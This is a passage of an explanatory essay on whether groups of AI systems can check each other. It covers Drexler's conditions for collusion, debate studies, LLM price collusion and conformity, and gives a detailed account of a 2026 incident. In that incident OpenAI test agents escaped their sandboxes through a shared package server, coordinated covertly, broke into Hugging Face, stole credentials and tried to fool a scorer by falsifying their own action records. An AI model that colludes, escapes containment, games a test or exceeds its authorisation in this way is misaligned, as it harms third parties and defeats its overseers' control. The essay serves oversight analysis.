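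Similar methods may also lead models to make similar mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, especially if they had been further trained to follow instructions. The analysis also suggests that changing a model's basic design may not be enough to increase diversity. Varying the later training might therefore be a better place to start, and it usually costs much less than building a model from scratch. But Goel and colleagues say that no one has yet worked out how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

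There is some reason for hope. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual cases. Companies could look for such models deliberately. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers already do something similar when they search for ways that several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them, instead of hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes. Such a failure had recently brought down an aircraft when one vibration affected all three of its redundant parts.

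A warehouse record of what arrived, or a phone call to a number the supplier gave years ago, may be a more useful second check for the wholesaler than another language model, because each has different weaknesses from any model that reads the invoice.

### How much partial diversity helps

A shared cause makes the most optimistic calculations wrong, but it doesn't make a second system worthless. If each system fails with probability *p*, and a proportion *s* of its failures comes from a cause that hits all of them, the chance that all *n* fail is roughly

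*s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1%, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two systems all fail | Five systems all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

With five systems, each tenfold cut in the share of failures common to all of them makes joint failure about ten times rarer. Adding a second system halves the chance that all systems fail together, even when half of all failures are shared. Going from two systems to five helps little until the shared portion is very small. The wholesaler, if it already has two auditors, should usually spend money on making them more different before hiring a third.

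The rule for combining the systems' answers also matters. The 15 models in the Colombian test did badly as voters, but a single dissenting auditor can protect the wholesaler if any objection holds up a payment. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. This approach works only where stopping is safe, and it creates false alarms. If 15 auditors each independently object to 1% of legitimate invoices, they will delay payment on about 14% of them.

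The wholesaler can estimate the shared part by planting forged invoices and counting how many get past every auditor. But supporting a limit of one in ten billion would take about 30 billion forgeries without a joint miss, by the same arithmetic as for a single agent, and that many tests is impractical. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that at such low failure rates, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

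## Drexler's plan for systems that check each other, and the evidence on collusion

Five auditors can all miss the same forged invoice because they share a weakness, or they can all spot it and say nothing. Collusion is a separate danger from shared error because making the auditors better at their job does not prevent it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can arrange AI systems so that collusion fails, even if the systems are far more intelligent than humans. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) adapts an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He traces the idea to a conversation in about 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it.

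### Proposers, critics and people who choose

Drexler argues that people need not build advanced AI as one superintelligent machine, or as many machines that act as one, though writers on AI risk often imagine weak humans facing such a system. He would divide a large task among systems with narrow jobs. Some would compete to propose and criticise plans. People would choose a plan, advised by systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while monitoring systems reported to people, who could revise the plan.

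Suppose a city needs a road bridge. Three AI systems from different makers each submit a design, five others look for faults, and a human engineer reads everything and chooses. One of the designers has learned to win contracts by using less steel where nobody checks, and its bridge has a joint that will crack after a few years of heavy lorries. If even one critic finds the bad joint and reports it, the engineer can reject the design without having known in advance which system was untrustworthy.

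Drexler concludes that a group of AI systems can give trustworthy answers even if none of its members is trustworthy. He still values alignment research, because better-aligned systems are more useful. But he rejects the idea that people can't safely use advanced AI without a breakthrough in alignment. Like Yampolskiy, he adds that making one system safe wouldn't make the world safe.

Drexler's argument about collusion is narrower than his plan. It covers systems that answer questions, and it assumes that developers can control what information those systems receive.

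### What makes collusion succeed or fail

Drexler lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it:

| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The rest can succeed without it | One is enough to expose the scheme |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
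| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows through limited channels |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, limited visibility |
| Shared knowledge | All know the situation | Systems lack knowledge of the wider situation |

Suppose each of the city's five critics has an 80% chance of going along with a cover-up of the bad joint, and each decides independently. If one objection is enough to make the engineer check the joint, the cover-up works only if all five keep quiet, which has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of happening. With twenty critics, the chance is about 1%. But if the city builds whatever most of the critics approve, the cover-up needs only three of the five and has about a 94% chance of success, and hiring more critics would generally raise that chance.

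Five copies of one model would probably all go along or all refuse, so the chance would stay near 80%. They might not need to communicate, because a system that knows the others are its copies can expect them to do what it does. This is why Drexler wants critics with different training and opposed objectives. He would also limit who can talk to whom. The critics could receive the drawings and send their findings directly to the engineer, without any contact with the designers or each other.

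Repetition matters because it lets systems trade favours. Suppose two systems each submit a design for every bridge and review the other's. If both keep quiet about faults, each earns 3 points. If only one reports a fault, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. If both report, each earns 1. For a single bridge, a system always does better by reporting, since it earns 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps quiet and 1 instead of 0 if the other reports.

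Suppose that after every bridge there is a 90% chance of another, and that once either system reports a fault, both will report faults from then on. Keeping quiet then earns an average of 3/0.1 = 30 points, while reporting now earns 4 + 9 = 13. In this example, keeping quiet earns more whenever the chance of another bridge is above one in three. Drexler would therefore use fixed models that don't remember earlier bridges, which makes each review a single decision.

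Drexler argues that this is practical because people who want good answers already have reasons to use varied critics and stable models. But critics can be wrong or dishonest, so the rule that one objection is enough works poorly when an engineer can't tell a real fault from an invented one.

### Debates before a weaker judge

Researchers have run experiments on this last problem using *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer.

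Early results on debate were mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) let debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see. They reported that human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when judges could see the same material as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden story.

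Consultancy may also have been too easy to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in the early experiments did worse with a consultant than with a debate when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed this handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). In their version, a strong model proposes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic can agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct.

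Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had the critic's argument. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is encouraging for the city if its engineer can check an objection by calculating the load on the joint.

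*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on questions that required reasoning about images. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate gave the overseer the best chance of success against a stronger system, but in every game the overseer's chance fell as the stronger system improved.

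Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with people as well as AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between two statements before the debate and again afterwards:

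| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people in debate, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, ended up no better than chance.

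The result for people is weaker evidence than it looks, because they started below 50%, and tossing a coin after the debate would have raised their score by almost nine points. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, 53 of whom were right afterwards, and guessing would get at least that many right about one time in eleven. But another group, apparently of 127 people, rose from 52% to 63% after reading debates, and guessing would very rarely produce a score that high. Debate therefore probably helps people slightly.

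Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues gave the arguing systems a reason to collude, so their experiments don't test whether a critic would speak up when it could gain by staying silent. They do show when honest criticism helps a judge, and Drexler's plan needs that help.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Economists have studied systems that do have something to gain from cooperating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. Each program could see the previous round's prices and learned from its own profits. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, two programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a monopoly.

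Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't send each other messages. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised them again. A program that undercut its rival therefore gained little, just as a bridge reviewer gains little from reporting a fault if its partner will retaliate. Adding firms weakened the effect, but with four firms the programs still made about 56% of the possible extra profit.

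Language models can reach high prices much faster. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price within a few hundred rounds, and that small changes to their instructions affected the size of the markup. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that AI sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly, and that some models colluded more than others. Both studies used simulated markets, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the results don't show how today's agents would behave in a real market.

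The pricing programs had separate rewards and, in the story, separate owners. They could still collude because high prices benefit both sellers at the customers' expense. The bridge designer and its critic could also both benefit at the city's expense if the city pays each a fee when construction starts. To prevent this, the city could pay the critic for each confirmed fault and take the money from the designer's fee. One system's gain would then be the other's loss, so no agreement could make both better off.

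This works less well with three or more systems, because two can cooperate against the rest. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents playing Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which players catch liars by challenging them. In 31 games, two players who had accepted a secret channel exchanged 1,869 messages. About 80% revealed the sender's cards, and 74% contained an explicit agreement not to challenge the partner. An auditor that agreed never to question a colleague's work would be colluding in much the same way. These figures come from agents that had accepted the channel, so they don't show how many would refuse it.

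### Private channels in cooperative teams

Agents on the same team have less reason to collude. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams shared jobs such as treating hospital patients, dividing up software tasks and scheduling meetings. They then opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without suggesting collusion, and repeated the test with 19 models.

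An AI judge rated the conversations as more collusive when the agents had the channel, by an average of about 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 5. But the two agents didn't reliably gain at their teammates' expense. Their advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce. In one example of the unprompted "collusion", an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which sounds like ordinary teamwork.

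Nakamura and colleagues then ran 50 trials with GPT-4.1-mini and did find a real advantage, but they had picked that model because its first result was high. When they told the two agents to maximise their own combined reward, the advantage increased for 15 of the 19 models. A private channel therefore seems much more dangerous when the agents already have a reason to work against the others. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies were much more likely to achieve their hidden aims.

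Auditing the private channel and verifying agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly. But restricting communication everywhere could backfire. When several agents each spread a different false claim, the others often rejected these claims in networks where everyone was at most two steps apart, because they could check with each other. The city should therefore keep the critics away from the designers, but preventing the critics from comparing evidence after they have submitted their own findings may be a mistake.

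### Organisations that lose the objection

Agents can also fail to check each other even when none of them has private aims. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared one agent with a team built from the same model on 12 tasks. In ten, an AI consultancy had to solve a business problem based on a real case in which an American agency took action against a company. The other two were software tasks, one for recommending news articles and one for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

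With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethical criteria. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only about 22% of the ethical gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters, who didn't rely on the AI judge's scores, gave single agents' proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for teams' proposals.

Managers divided the work into pieces, and an agent making financial projections rarely considered the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents raised concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software trial, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent reviewing it had written a more balanced program, but approved the proposal without pointing out the conflict.

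These teams are not a fair test of Drexler's plan, since their members shared a model and were supposed to cooperate. But they reveal a gap in the rule that one defector is enough. A critic that finds the bad joint can't protect the city if the other agents can remove the critic from the email list. The critic needs to be able to reach the engineer directly, and the engineer needs the authority to stop construction.

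The problem also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was as large as before in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with the GPT models. Better training of individual agents can therefore greatly improve a team, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Copies that follow the crowd

Agents may copy the majority even without a shared task. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents built from the same model on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics ranging from politics to cats and dogs. One agent at a time saw a list of the other agents' opinions and chose a side.

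They write *m* for the balance of opinion, which runs from −1 if everyone holds opinion B to 1 if everyone holds opinion A. The chance that an agent chooses A is close to

½ × [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own preference for A. If *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2, an agent chooses A about 69% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only about 4% of the time when everyone else has chosen B. A group that starts with B will therefore tend to stay with B, even though every member would lean towards A in an evenly divided group.

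The group can get stuck only if *β* is greater than 1 and the preference is weaker than a critical value,

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) × artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When *β* is 2, the critical value is about 0.27, so a preference of 0.3 would eventually bring the group back to A. De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where groups can get stuck for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for a GPT model. On other questions the groups recovered. Gemma agents always returned to preferring renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when nearly all of them started on the other side.

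A minority that never changes its opinion can also change a group's opinion, and the change may last after the minority leaves. In some cases a minority of less than 10% was enough. These agents had no memory and no evidence to discuss, and were instructed to reply only with an opinion. Real reviewers would have drawings and calculations to rely on, so they might conform less. The researchers also call an agent "aligned" when it follows its model's default opinion, which needn't be a good one.

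Conformity was still a problem in Carro and colleagues' debate experiments, where the AI panels had evidence to discuss. The researchers gave AI judges different starting beliefs and let them deliberate after reading a debate. In three-judge panels of one model, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the figures were 19% and 26%, so outnumbered judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Discussion also raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of one model. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve its final accuracy.

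In the bridge example, this suggests collecting each critic's findings before it sees the others'. People may need the same precaution, since weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of human judges from 46% to 65%, while discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy.

### Großmann's argument about groups

Großmann draws on all three studies of agent groups to argue that alignment "does not compose", meaning that individually aligned systems can form a group that isn't aligned. Aligning each system is enough to make deployment safe only if the systems stay safe when they interact. If people need a separate test of whether the group is aligned, then aligning each system wasn't enough. The same problem arises when an aligned group interacts with other groups, companies and governments that have their own incentives.

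Some harms also come from feedback that can't be seen in any single decision. In an example Großmann takes from research on predictive policing, a program sends more police to an area, they observe more crime there, and the program uses their reports to send even more police. Each decision is based on accurate reports, but together the decisions can concentrate police in one place for no good reason.

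The three group studies support his conclusion less directly than it may seem. Shen and colleagues measured how well proposals followed a developer's ethical principles, De Marzo and colleagues measured departures from a default opinion, and Nakamura and colleagues measured departures from a shared goal. Großmann acknowledges that these measures differ and that none of the studies began with perfectly aligned agents. A perfectly aligned agent might have noticed that its team was going wrong and refused to continue. The studies still matter in practice because they show that the imperfect alignment developers can achieve today doesn't reliably carry over to a group.

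Großmann's argument is also compatible with Drexler's, because if a group can behave worse than its members, it can also behave better. A group's behavior depends on how its members interact, so people have to test the whole group as well as each system in it.

Großmann wants society to become more resilient because such tests will miss things. He would monitor the effects of AI after release and keep reassessing which uses need restrictions. If agents flooded a public office with applications, for example, he thinks their developers and the office should respond together. He also wants the people and companies that deploy agents or give them resources to remain identifiable and responsible for the results. These measures are sensible, but they work only if problems appear early enough for people to respond.

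### Which of Drexler's conditions hold up

Diversity among the systems has the best support. Panels of different models resisted bad majorities better than panels of copies did, and the auditors in Goel and colleagues' study were more lenient towards models similar to themselves. Much of this protection disappears if all the critics come from one maker. Using different makers helps, but it doesn't guarantee different judgement. The number of systems matters much less. More firms made price collusion harder, but extra judges added little.

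Drexler's claim that a single defector can break collusion is plausible but largely untested. One good critique can be enough when the judge checks it. To test whether a critic would defect, researchers would have to reward some critics for hiding a known fault and measure how often another critic exposes it. They would also have to vary who rewards the critics, because a shared reward can give every critic a reason to stay silent.

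The evidence on communication between agents is mixed. Private channels do the most harm when agents already have conflicting goals, and open discussion can help honest agents catch false claims. Controlling the channels may also be harder than Drexler assumes, because agents can find their own ways to communicate, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Drexler's preference for single decisions fits the pricing experiments, where repetition and visible prices were enough to sustain collusion without any messages. It is also the condition that current uses of AI are most likely to break. Agents that spend weeks on the same construction project, keep notes and see each other's work have many opportunities to reward each other for not reporting errors, whereas a system that reviews one drawing and then forgets it has none.

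## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI put each of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face in a *sandbox*, a sealed computing environment with no direct internet access. It gave each agent its own test to pass and gave them no way to talk to one another. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 of these agents still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

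The fullest accounts are two reports from 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and *chains of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

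### Two months of warnings

The messages began during training. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory, the program OpenAI's agents used to install software, asking for a missing file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and started leaving their own. By 26 May agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

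On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. But they advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July, and staff discovered only during the repair that agents had taken it over. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still hadn't understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

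Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts in hindsight that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

### Five days in July

ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden code, called a *flag*. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible because the known flaw couldn't lead to the flag.

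On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon began sharing files and assigning each other jobs.

On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to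 the public.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

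OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents breaking into its internal systems, and staff investigating the break-in found the stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI thus learned that its own agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

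### An attempt to fool a check that didn't exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, including the impossible ones. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way.

OpenAI had not set up that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, any of the agents could have submitted its flag and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the imagined scorer, including by falsifying records of their own actions. They targeted Hugging Face partly to search its servers for information about how the scoring worked.

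The two reports differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI describes the agents mainly as trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues analysed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. An AI did this sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it carefully. Both reports support the conclusion that the agents were trying to get a passing score rather than to harm Hugging Face.

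They understood the rules. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI looked for the origins of this behaviour in the models' training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs behind the main model in the attack, as did probing the surrounding computer systems when the expected tools didn't work.

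OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official messaging tool, and it believes this led them to communicate through unapproved channels too. In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

The impossible tasks gave these habits more opportunity to appear. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that a model had solved before. This may be partly because an agent that can't finish its task keeps running, and so has more time to find the board. OpenAI had designed the main model to be highly persistent.

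It is well established that training sometimes rewarded cheating and that the agents later cheated. It is a plausible inference that those rewards caused the later cheating. Training a similar model without them and giving it the same tasks would be a stronger test. Wijk and colleagues couldn't investigate this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the training and OpenAI had locked the main model away after the attack.

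The investigators' evidence has other weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. It often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking label, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators believe they had over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, so the overall numbers are probably about right. Their finding that agents very rarely tried to hide from people is less certain, because GPT-5.6 Sol could have missed or excused the exceptions.

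### Would ordinary security have been enough?

OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI's products use to keep models within bounds, and without a second model to review risky actions. OpenAI monitored chains of thought elsewhere, but it had focused on agents doing coding work for its staff rather than on research tests.

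The sandboxes were supposed to make this safe, but the security system had a common-cause failure. All the sandboxes relied on Artifactory, so weaknesses in that one program allowed the agents both to communicate and to escape.

OpenAI has since tested what its other safeguards would have done. Adding the instructions and software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

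These findings, some of them preliminary, come from a company assessing its own safeguards, and they do not rule out another failure. If the number of attackers had also fallen by a factor of 100, about seven would have remained, and it took only one to find the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. An earlier alert might not have helped much either, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

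Still, fairly ordinary measures would probably have prevented this attack. OpenAI could have stopped the test in June, or kept it stopped in July until somebody understood the messages. It could also have given each agent a separate copy of Artifactory with no outside connection. Fixing known flaws would not have been enough, because the agents found new ones. The attack shows that a leading developer with strong reasons to keep its agents contained failed to do so after repeated warnings. It doesn't show that control is impossible, since ordinary measures would probably have worked, and it has little to do with undecidability.

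Better security may also become harder to maintain as agents improve. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent that can disable its monitor is a much harder problem than one that can only evade it. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose because it assumes agents will break some of them.

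### Many agents but little diversity

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of Drexler's conditions for collusion were present, including shared histories, open communication and repeated contact.

The agents usually shared their discoveries, even when they had nothing to gain and their separate tasks and scores might have given them a reason to look after themselves. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so the others could learn from the result. Others recruited volunteers for these experiments and pressured any that hesitated. One agent coordinated so much of the work that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received jobs from it, directly or through others.

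Having many agents made the misconduct more effective. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Having many agents also made the misconduct spread. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

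That sentence has become the best-known line from the investigation, and Großmann quotes it too, but it may overstate the role of imitation. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, and 25 had received an assignment. Agents also rushed to join after news that the break-in had worked, so some may have been responding to a new opportunity rather than to other agents' example. Researchers could separate these two explanations by giving some agents the same technical information without any sign that other agents were using it.

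The presence of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't prevent the attack, though both models came from OpenAI. OpenAI selected transcripts for the investigators by searching for contact with the main board. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for about 10% of those transcripts but only about 5% of the attackers. It may have been less willing to join, or its agents may have had less time. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of Artifactory. Misconduct could therefore spread between models whose agents never ran at the same time.

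All this is strong evidence against relying on large numbers of similar agents, but it is much weaker evidence about agents from rival makers with opposed aims, because none took part.

### Agents that objected

A few agents held back. One concluded that another agent's work on Hugging Face was malicious and decided to avoid it. Another had gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept exploring with stolen credentials. Neither decision stopped the attack. Others may also have refused, since up to about 50 of the 533 agents on the board didn't join quickly, but some of these may have been busy.

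One objection did stop a plan. An agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The veto worked because the first agent asked before acting and treated one objection as decisive. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and went ahead when none did.

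Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered reporting what they had seen. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one wrote. Some instead posted their concerns on the message board, which the attackers were using.

None of the 1,200 agents alerted a person. If each had independently had a one in 400 chance of doing so, there would have been a 95% chance that at least one did. But nearly all were copies of the same model, so their choices probably weren't independent.

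A reporting channel might have helped the few agents that considered reporting, just as the critic in the bridge example needs a way to contact the engineer directly. OpenAI could test this by running a similar exercise in a properly isolated environment, giving the agents a clearly marked way to contact staff, and counting how many use it.

### The defenders' tools

Hugging Face had to analyse the attack before it knew who was behind it. ThreatCluster's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, a short summary by a security news service, reports that commercial AI models couldn't help because their safeguards blocked the attack code that investigators needed to examine. The attacking agents were running with their safeguards switched off.

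Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with their analysis until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. They call this access crucial to their work. They were in OpenAI's offices when they asked for it, and a company under attack may have to wait much longer for permission or never get it.

Hugging Face says of the attack that it "detected and dissected it largely with AI of our own". According to ThreatCluster, these tools detected unusual activity and helped investigators work through more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face locked the agents out about two days after they first extracted data from its servers, too late to prevent the theft of private code and data. It is hard to know how much AI sped up the response, since nobody can rerun the attack against a team without it. Many of the agents had also stopped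 the day before the lockout, so the lockout wasn't the only reason the attack ended.

Hugging Face, a separate company with its own monitoring, noticed the attack and cut off access while OpenAI was still unaware of it. It also didn't need a supplier's permission to use its own AI. This is the best evidence for plurality in the incident, although the 1,200 agents didn't restrain one another. ThreatCluster recommends that other organisations run their own models for security work, which seems sensible for those that can afford the staff and computers.

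### Incidents at other companies

Other developers' agents have also exceeded their limits. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Because the total covers such different behaviour, it doesn't measure how often agents break into real systems. Comparing the safety of each company's agents would also require knowing how many it runs. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have reportedly set up improvised message boards too, which makes it less likely that the communication came from something peculiar to OpenAI's training.

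METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not do either for the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

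## Spreading AI widely: from OpenAI's founding argument to plural AI

Hugging Face could study the July attack with its own AI, which no supplier could switch off. The idea that people are safer when many of them have powerful AI goes back at least to OpenAI's founding.

### OpenAI's founding argument

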